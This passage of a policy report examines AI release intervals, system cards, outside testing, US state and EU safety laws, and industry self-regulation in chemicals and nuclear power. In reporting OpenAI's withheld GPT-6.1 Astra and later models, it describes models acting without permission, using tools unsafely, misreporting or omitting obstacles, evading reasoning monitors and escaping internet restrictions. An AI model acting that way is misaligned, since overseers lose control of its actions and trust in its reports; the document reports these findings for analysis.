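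| Developer | Versions in 2025 | Average interval | Versions in 2026 | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 72 days | 6 | 57 days |
| Anthropic | 4 | 91 days | 8 | 44 days |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | about 240 days | 3 | 119 days |
| xAI | 3 | about 135 days | 4 | 67 days |
| Meta | 1 | – | 4 | 368 days to the first, then about 8 weeks |

The exact figures depend on what counts as a main version. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-size model from September 2025, scored higher on Epoch's index than Anthropic's larger Opus 4.1. Including it would reduce Anthropic's average for 2025 to 68 days. The interval still fell in 2026 for every developer with enough releases to compare.

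Shorter intervals don't necessarily mean each release gets less attention. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* observes that the jumps in capability between leading models have become faster but smaller. A developer that turns one large release into three small ones may have about the same amount to test. But it has three launch dates to meet, and any test that takes a fixed number of weeks fills more of each interval.

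### Three weeks of testing and seven weeks in the lead

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score for each model. GPT-4 led it for roughly a year after March 2023, and no model has since led for as long. According to The Decoder, the leader changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. These figures run to about June 2026.

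OpenAI and Google reported that no outside evaluator had continuous access to their early-2026 flagship models for more than three weeks. Suppose Halden, the hypothetical developer, has finished a model that would lead the index until a rival's launch seven weeks later. If Halden waits three weeks for outside testers, it leads for only four weeks, losing 43% of its time at the top. If the rival also waits three weeks, Halden still leads for all seven weeks. Neither company therefore falls behind the other by testing if both do it, which is the situation Askell and colleagues describe.

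Longer steps look worse by this measure. The 30 days that a developer may give the American government under the June 2026 order would use up more than half of the seven weeks, and a human trial lasting two or three months would use up all seven.

This comparison probably overstates the pressure. Outside testers often start on an early version while the company is still finishing the model, so three weeks of testing may delay the launch by only a few days or not at all. The seven-week figure also tracks models rather than companies, so it counts a change in the lead when OpenAI replaces its own leading model, even though no competitor has gained anything.

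In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had given Anthropic its first lead on the index since 2024. According to the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI had led for about six months, from the release of GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025 until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and had replaced its own leading model several times in that period. Three weeks is about 12% of those six months.

Even the change of lead in June is uncertain. ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, but Epoch's own table has GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead, at 161.3 to 161.0. Both scores have margins of error of several points, so some of the 17 changes of lead may be too small for customers to notice.

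Competition intensified in the autumn. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index. A company that delayed its model by three weeks that month would have launched it after both rivals had announced theirs.

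### Fast releases with long cards

The companies that release most often do not always publish the thinnest documents, as they should if competition simply wore down every safety practice. Anthropic is the clearest counterexample. It had the shortest average interval between releases of the five developers in 2026 and published the longest card. Google released main versions less than half as often as Anthropic, yet its cards are much shorter, even allowing for the separate reports that go with them.

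OpenAI's two latest flagship cards also came out on time. The GPT-6 Astra card is dated 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on release day, 17 November, with separate sections on biology, hacking and AI self-improvement. It also reports some unfavourable results. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

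These cards are evidence against the crude version of the racing argument, but not against the version about delay, because a company with enough staff can write a long card while it finishes the model. They also suggest that competition can't explain the differences between developers. All five face roughly the same competitive pressure, yet Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages and xAI once published nothing for six weeks.

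xAI is a counterexample of another kind. In May 2026 it agreed to let CAISI test its models, although it had specified no outside testers in its card for Grok 4.1. A company trying to catch up has more reason than most to avoid anything that might hold up a launch. However, CAISI also tests models after release, and NIST announced no minimum testing time, so the agreement may have cost xAI little.

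### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case for the racing argument, because withholding a model is the most extreme form of delay. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, it said it would not release it.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report its actions accurately.

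Jain described a trade-off with what developers call laziness, a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A model that tries harder to get past obstacles may also try harder to get past the ones its user intended, so the fault was closely related to an improvement customers wanted.

OpenAI kept releasing products while it worked on the problem. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) reports that it launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matched the withheld one at coding and computer use for a fifth of the price. OpenAI also introduced dots, an agent that keeps working after its user has gone offline. These releases limited the commercial damage from withholding the model. The withheld model's place in the range also helped, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

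GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement, which is about as long as the median leading model stays at the top of Epoch's index. The delay from the planned October release was between two and a half and seven weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The timing suggests that OpenAI had Anthropic in mind, but it may instead have released the model as soon as it was ready.

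Poor reporting was one of OpenAI's two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, and it is unclear how far the company fixed this in GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the card, the new model performed about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It may still be much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but without scores for that model, outsiders can't tell whether the new one had improved enough or OpenAI had become more willing to accept the problem.

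The episode still shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up several weeks for safety when no law requires it, though the company may not have acted against its commercial interests. 梁 cites investment analysts who thought the decision made commercial sense, because a data leak or a destructive mistake could have led to customers' claims, penalties from regulators and a lasting loss of trust. OpenAI also made the announcement days after disclosing that one of its models in training had got around its internet restrictions, and shortly before the president was due to meet AI executives in Washington.

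### What else could explain the pattern?

**Reputation** is the most serious rival explanation because it would produce many of the same outcomes. Anyone can see on launch day that a system card is missing. Journalists wrote about the late cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 within weeks, and both developers have since published their cards more promptly. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute had to read many cards closely to show that human trials had become rare.

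The two explanations, fear of delay and concern for reputation, differ on steps that are quick but hard to see. OpenAI could have kept automated persuasion tests without delaying a launch, yet it dropped persuasion from its framework, and few customers would have noticed. The number of outside testers named in the cards has grown, but their testing time, which the cards rarely give, is still short. Both facts fit concern for reputation slightly better than fear of delay. But these are only two cases, and OpenAI may have decided that persuasion was a smaller danger than hacking or biology.

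**Customers and liability** help explain which faults companies take most seriously. Askell and colleagues point out that companies tend to underinvest in preventing harm to third parties, because neither the company nor its customers bear the cost. An agent that exceeds its authority can damage the files or accounts of the business that pays for it, and that business can complain, sue or leave. A model that helps someone make a pathogen mostly harms people who have never bought anything from the developer. If the harm is large enough, the company may also be unable to pay for it.

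On this account, tests that protect customers should hold up better than tests that protect everyone else. The withheld model, the expansion of prompt injection tests and the decline of human trials in biology all fit that prediction. But OpenAI and Anthropic still devote long sections of their system cards to biological weapons, and they restrict what their models will do in that field in ways that customers often find inconvenient. Customers also can't judge most of these risks, so their influence probably extends only to the faults they can see.

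**Staff beliefs** can explain differences between companies that face the same competition. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, a worst case they don't consider realistic. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios investigation based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some employees thought that some next-generation models might never be released because they had become harder to control in internal tests. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay launches, and Anthropic said it had postponed one stage of training to strengthen safety.

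These accounts make it more plausible that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra out of real concern. They explain the whole pattern less well, since employees who worry about biological weapons would presumably want more human trials, not fewer. A company also benefits when people believe its unreleased models are too powerful to sell, though these employees were describing a loss of control, which does little to promote a company's products.

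**Government pressure** best explains the growth of government testing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a preview limited to "trusted partners". *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the American government had asked for this limit so that it could assess the model's capabilities. After that request and the suspension of Fable 5, developers had less to lose by cooperating early. If the government treats every leading developer the same way, none of them falls behind the others. The next section examines how law may add to this pressure.

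Even without competitors, a company might have moved from human trials to automated tests, which cost less to repeat, and that shift could account for much of the change in system cards. But it would have had less reason to give outside testers only two or three weeks.

### Why timing can't prove the cause

Between 2023 and 2026, release intervals shortened and human trials became rare, but much else changed too. Models became more capable, automated tests improved, companies had serious security incidents, and governments began to intervene. With only five leading developers and a few years of releases, no statistical method could reliably separate these influences.

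Lighter testing may also have made the faster pace of releases possible, because a developer that stops running a three-month trial can release models more often. Lighter testing and faster releases would then appear together in the record even if rivals had put no pressure on the developer.

The companies' own reasons are better evidence than the dates. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that their willingness to pause, or to apply certain safeguards, depended partly on what other developers did. Competition is therefore a stated cause of the change in those promises. Its link to shorter outside tests and missing human trials is still an inference. If developers published when each outside evaluation began and ended, and whether the launch waited for it, researchers could check whether a company's tests get shorter when a rival is about to launch.

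## Have laws turned these norms into duties?

Laws in California and the European Union now cover part of what developers once did voluntarily, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The system card has the strongest legal backing, because all three states require a safety report by the day a new model launches. Outside testing has weaker backing. The EU expects it but allows exceptions, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. None of these laws gives a government routine access to models before release, and much of what they enforce comes from the company's own safety framework.

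### What the laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Legislators therefore knew they were turning an existing norm into a duty.

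New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the original rules with ones much closer to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

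All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the state laws as an emerging de facto national standard.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced models. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

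| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety document | Safety framework, and a report by the launch of each model | As in California, but the framework must be "in detail" | As in California, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | Report to the EU's AI Office; public summary only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
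| Outside testing or audit | Not required; developers describe how they use outsiders | Not required; same description | Yearly audit of compliance | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Government access to models | No | No | No | If the Commission demands it as an enforcement measure |
| Developers covered | Large ones for the framework and risk results; all frontier developers for a basic report | Same | Same; audits for large ones only | Providers of the most advanced models |
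| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but no more than $1 million per violation in California. The civil penalties for missing reports in the three states apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that doesn't publish the required basic report faces no such penalty.

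### A deadline for the system card

The White House commitments of 2023 set no deadline for a company's report. Under SB 53, a developer must publish one by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A system card counts if it contains the required information. For a large developer, that information includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

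If SB 53 had been in force in July 2025, xAI could not lawfully have waited until 42 days after launch to publish a required report, as it did with the card for Grok 4. Calling a model experimental does not exempt it. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, and the only exception is access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A public preview or a release to a few paying partners therefore needs a report.

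The computing threshold also makes it harder to claim that a new model is exempt because it isn't at the frontier. Unlike a threshold tied to the "current industry frontier", it doesn't rise when a competitor releases a better model. But developers may need less computing power in future to reach the same abilities, and a model trained below the threshold needs no report even if it has dangerous abilities. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

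Developers still have considerable freedom to decide when an update is a substantial modification. SB 53 doesn't define the term, but it requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides. Google's Deep Think update, for example, came out six weeks after SB 53 took effect and performed far better than the previous version, though Google said the underlying model was the same. The update would probably have needed a new report under a rule based on performance, but a developer can instead adopt a rule based on the underlying model, which might not have required one.

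There is some evidence that developers published system cards more promptly around the time SB 53 became law. The most serious delays in the record, those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, came before Newsom signed it. Every card in the sample of 2026 releases with exact dates was out by launch day. But xAI published a card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, and Google had one for Gemini 3 Pro by that month, before the duty took effect. The companies may have been preparing for it, responding to months of criticism, or both.

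### What companies may leave out

In all three states, developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than the voluntary arrangement, in which a company could leave something out without telling anyone.

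However, the laws require only summaries, so a company will often have nothing it needs to redact. It could describe six weeks of biological testing in a paragraph and omit the number of questions, the scoring rules and the score that would have caused alarm. The laws also don't require any particular test, so a developer can legally stop running trials with human participants unless its own framework promised them.

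The European rules are less useful to the public, because customers learn less about a model's risks than they would from an American system card. Under *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the fuller account of those risks goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, so the regulator may learn more than it would from a system card. When a company sells the same model in both places, the American requirement to publish gives the public some of the missing information.

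State officials also receive some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have similar rules. These summaries may cover unreleased models, which is the closest the state laws come to giving the government early access, but officials receive only the company's account of its tests, not the model. The reports are exempt from public records requests.

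Developers must also report a "critical safety incident", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The definition is narrow, covering a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in at another company that hurts no one, like the one OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face's systems, may not qualify.

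### When a developer can do without outside testers

The laws in California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but don't require them to use any. A company could probably comply by writing that it used none. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that legislators removed a requirement for third-party audits from the final version of the New York law. But they gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could use this power to find out how long testers had a model and which version they received, but it is less clear that it could require the testing itself.

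The EU Code is the only one of these texts that sets out what access outside testers should have to a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, the large-scale risks that the most advanced models may pose. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Few private testers of flagship models from early 2026 are known to have had all three.

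A signatory can go without outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when it can show that the new model is as safe as one that has already met the Code's requirements. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this depends on similar benchmark results and other shared characteristics, such as architecture. Usually only the developer of both models has enough information to make the comparison. The exception is reasonable for minor updates, but similar overall scores can hide a difference in one dangerous skill. Anthropic's reliance on its Fable 5 assessment for Opus 5 carries the same risk.

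The second exception applies when a developer can't secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Without it, a shortage of evaluators could block a release through no fault of the developer. But a developer can also fail to find an evaluator because it asked too late. Suppose Halden, the hypothetical developer, asks three evaluators on a Monday to start work the following week, and all three are busy. Whether Halden made a reasonable effort depends on how much notice it could have given. Developers that release models faster will face this problem more often, so regulators would need to ask when a developer first contacted evaluators as well as how many it contacted.

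### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Every year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with access to experts in frontier model safety. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result.

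The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The public learns more this way than under the White House accord of September 2026, whose signatories agreed to hire auditors but not to publish the auditors' findings.

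In these audits, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the rules, including its own framework, but doesn't have to retest the model. If the framework lets the company rely on a weak biological test, the auditor may correctly report that the company complied. Even the state's attorney general is entitled only to a redacted version of the report.

The ban on financial interests may also miss some conflicts. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers a commercial partnership without shared ownership, such as Anthropic's with Accenture, which owns Faculty.

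The audits also start late. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later. The rule on publishing a report at launch has no later start date, so it appears to apply from 2027. If OpenAI keeps to its 2026 average of one main release every 57 days, it will release about seven more models between December 2026 and the start of the audit requirement. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public audit report could come well into 2028. The delay gives companies and auditors time to prepare, but large developers don't need two years to write a framework, because California already requires one.

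### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The state laws can make a voluntary promise enforceable. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and in California it can face a penalty if it doesn't. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released a month after SB 53 took effect, shows how difficult this requirement may be to apply.

OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity capability "high", the first time one of its models had received that rating. The Midas Project argues that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case the model itself pursued the wrong goals. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote near the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's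 standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant these safeguards to apply only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can't act on its own for long has fewer opportunities to do harm by pursuing its own goals. But if the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, the company needed a way to tell whether the model had it. Without a reliable test, the cautious course was to apply the safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 required stronger protections. OpenAI's acknowledgement on page 29 also suggests that the company knew before the release that others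 might read the framework differently.

SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework, but to settle the dispute, a court would still have to decide what OpenAI's framework required. Only California's attorney general can bring the case, so the Midas Project can't sue under this law.

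Even a successful case would cost OpenAI little in fines. Gallagher compares the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation with the company's valuation, then $730 billion. Revenue is a better measure of what a company can afford, and Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at the time at nearly $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. The fine isn't the only deterrent, though, because a court ruling that a leading developer had broken its safety promises could also hurt its standing with customers and investors.

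Officials also need evidence, and often only employees know whether a company followed its own procedures. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the most serious risks when they report a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators, the kind of contact at issue in the dispute over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals.

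The European Commission will be less reliant on insiders. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the measures it can take from August 2026. The Commission could ask a company when it hired its evaluators and what they received, and then examine the model itself. California will provide a little more information from January 2027, when its emergency office and attorney general must begin anonymised yearly reports on safety incidents and on disclosures by employees. Readers may learn how many problems there were but not which developers had them.

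### Could Washington override the states?

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there is no full federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Trump administration would prefer one set of federal rules, and on 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations that called for overriding state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the recommendations included no federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards to replace those laws.

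Hochul still signed the amended New York law a week later, and Illinois passed its law that summer. The administration's own arrangements with developers, including the testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 and the September accord, remained voluntary in December 2026. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, publishing system cards would again be voluntary for American developers under American law.

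The case for a single national rule is reasonable. A model released over the internet reaches every state at once, so its developer has to follow different reporting deadlines and definitions if the states disagree. New York and Illinois, for example, require separate disclosure statements naming many of a private developer's owners. But the three laws share most of their definitions, and a developer can use the same system card for all of them. The burden comes more from paperwork than from conflicting safety rules, so a national law could remove it without weakening the safety requirements.

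The state laws also allow for federal rules. California and New York can let a developer meet their incident reporting requirements by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois allows a federal standard to replace its law more broadly, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. California's SB 53 also makes an exception where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a contract for classified testing required a company to keep a result secret, SB 53 might not require the company to publish it.

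### A floor or a ceiling?

One argument for seeing these laws as a floor is that they require safety reports from all competing companies, including those with little reputation for safety to protect. Without a legal duty, a company that spends time on a report may worry that its competitors won't. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, read the European Code as a minimum standard that might influence what people expect of developers elsewhere.

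The Future of Life Institute saw fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines neared, which also supports this view. xAI is an example of why a legal deadline might help. It published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a more complete framework in August, six months after the date it had set itself under the Seoul commitments.

The strongest evidence for a ceiling comes from Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for each. Anthropic's more detailed promises stayed in the older policy, which she says is not legally binding. Two months later, the company dropped its commitment to pause, and the law gave California no obvious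 way to object.

This is predictable when the law penalises companies for breaking promises they write themselves. Suppose Halden promises to run five named tests before every launch and to give outside evaluators at least four weeks. If it misses one test and cuts the evaluators' time to three weeks, it has broken its framework twice. A competitor that promises only to "conduct appropriate evaluations" can do less testing and still comply with the law. Halden's lawyers will probably advise it to copy the competitor's wording, even if its engineers intend to keep running the tests.

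The law would not have preserved Anthropic's pause commitment even if it had covered the company's full policy, because a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore lower its own standard, but it must do so publicly, which is better than doing so secretly.

Firm promises can also distort a company's judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could force a slowdown. He doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Still, a legal penalty would increase the pressure unless someone outside the company checked its conclusions. Numerical limits have a similar weakness, because a company that knows the limit has a reason to train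 a model until it just passes. xAI set a limit of 50% on a test of lying, then released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, though that may be a coincidence.

The argument that legal minimums become ceilings has so far fit safety frameworks better than system cards. SB 53 requires summaries, but five months after it took effect, Anthropic published a 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI reported unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra that no state law specifically required. These companies clearly have reasons to publish besides the law. They could cut their cards to the legal minimum later, particularly if customers lose interest, but the leading cards still exceed it.

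China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers of public-facing services that can influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The measures don't require a public system card, and Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for individual models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies, and urged Z.ai to move beyond "passive deference to regulation". China had no strong voluntary norm before the rules, and its companies seem to have done roughly what the rules required and published little else.

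If legislators wrote stricter standards into law, they could easily choose tests that are out of date within a year. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength for this reason. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but objects to leaving the job to the companies. She points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Under a related proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, governments would set the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

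Either approach would make Illinois's audits more valuable, because the auditor could compare a company's work with a standard the company hadn't written. New York has taken a smaller step in this direction. From January 2027, a large developer must describe "in detail" in its framework how it handles each required subject, including its thresholds and its use of outside evaluators. If officials enforce the "in detail" requirement, a developer could violate the law by writing a framework that is too vague.

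## How long have voluntary safety norms lasted in other industries?

Other industries have run voluntary safety programmes for decades. American nuclear operators started theirs in 1979, the American chemical industry in 1989 and makers of synthetic DNA in 2009, and all three still exist. Whether they made their members safer is much less certain. The evidence that they did is strongest for nuclear power, where a regulator could close a plant.

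### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies were already unpopular in America, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of them fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it.

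Under the codes, companies had to keep reducing pollution but not by any set amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress. A decade later, one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, worked. They used the toxic chemical releases that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care, and the rest were the comparison group. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl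 alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for its size and line of business that year.

Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable firms and improved more slowly. When King and Lenox looked only at what changed as firms joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. But they found no sign that it helped. The industry cut toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period. Someone who looked only at members would have seen pollution fall and might well have credited the programme.

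Few firms joined or left during those years, which makes the second test weak. In a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger add that firms may have joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, which would make the programme look worse than it was. They tried to correct for this, but the result in the published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), is worse for the programme. Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

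The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%, though another method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme may have done better on accidents because they make the news and cost the company money, whereas few people notice a gradual rise in emissions. That would fit the pattern in AI, where a missing system card draws attention within days but a missing human trial does not.

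The association later made its rules stricter. Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings but then changed the programme's leadership, added outside verification and designed a system for disciplining members. He saw early signs that the changes were working.

Certification by an independent auditor became mandatory from 2005, but later studies did not find the improvement he hoped for. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compares 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010, and finds no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) finds no significant effect on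 accidents. A likely reason is that auditors certified that a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, but did not limit its emissions.

The Responsible Care programme has continued despite this. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that it has run for more than 35 years in the United States and that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits.

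### Inspection by peers in nuclear power

Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They feared that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them, hence the title of Joseph Rees's standard account, *Hostages of Each Other*. They also acted outside INPO to protect the industry's reputation. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence about both companies came out, other plant owners pressed them to settle.

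INPO inspects plants, collects good practice, and gives operators report cards and recommendations. In 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but operators also have a financial reason to comply. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, which also uses INPO's inspections to set premiums.

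Besides the insurer, plants answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has full-time inspectors on site and can revoke a licence. INPO once used this threat to force out the chief executive and the chief operating officer of a plant's owner, by passing damaging information about the company to the NRC.

Rees regards INPO as highly successful, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* agrees. Unlike the evidence on chemicals, Rees's evidence rests on well over a hundred interviews, which are good for learning how pressure works inside an industry but can't show how safe the plants would have been without INPO. Because every operator joined, there is no comparison group, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note for several industry programmes. The NRC also became stricter after the accident, which must account for some of the improvement.

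A regulator that backs up voluntary norms can also fail to act. In autumn 2001 NRC inspectors suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an order to shut it down. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to a report by the agency's inspector general summarised in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. The following February, when INPO had existed for 22 years, workers found a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel.

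### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order could supply part of a dangerous virus without knowing it. In 2009 five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and refuse orders they can't clear. The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

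Screening costs money because someone with training has to examine the matches, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. As DNA gets cheaper, screening also takes up a larger share of the price. If checking an order costs $5 on average, that is 1% of a $500 order, but 10% if the price falls to $50. A company outside the consortium can avoid this cost and deliver sooner.

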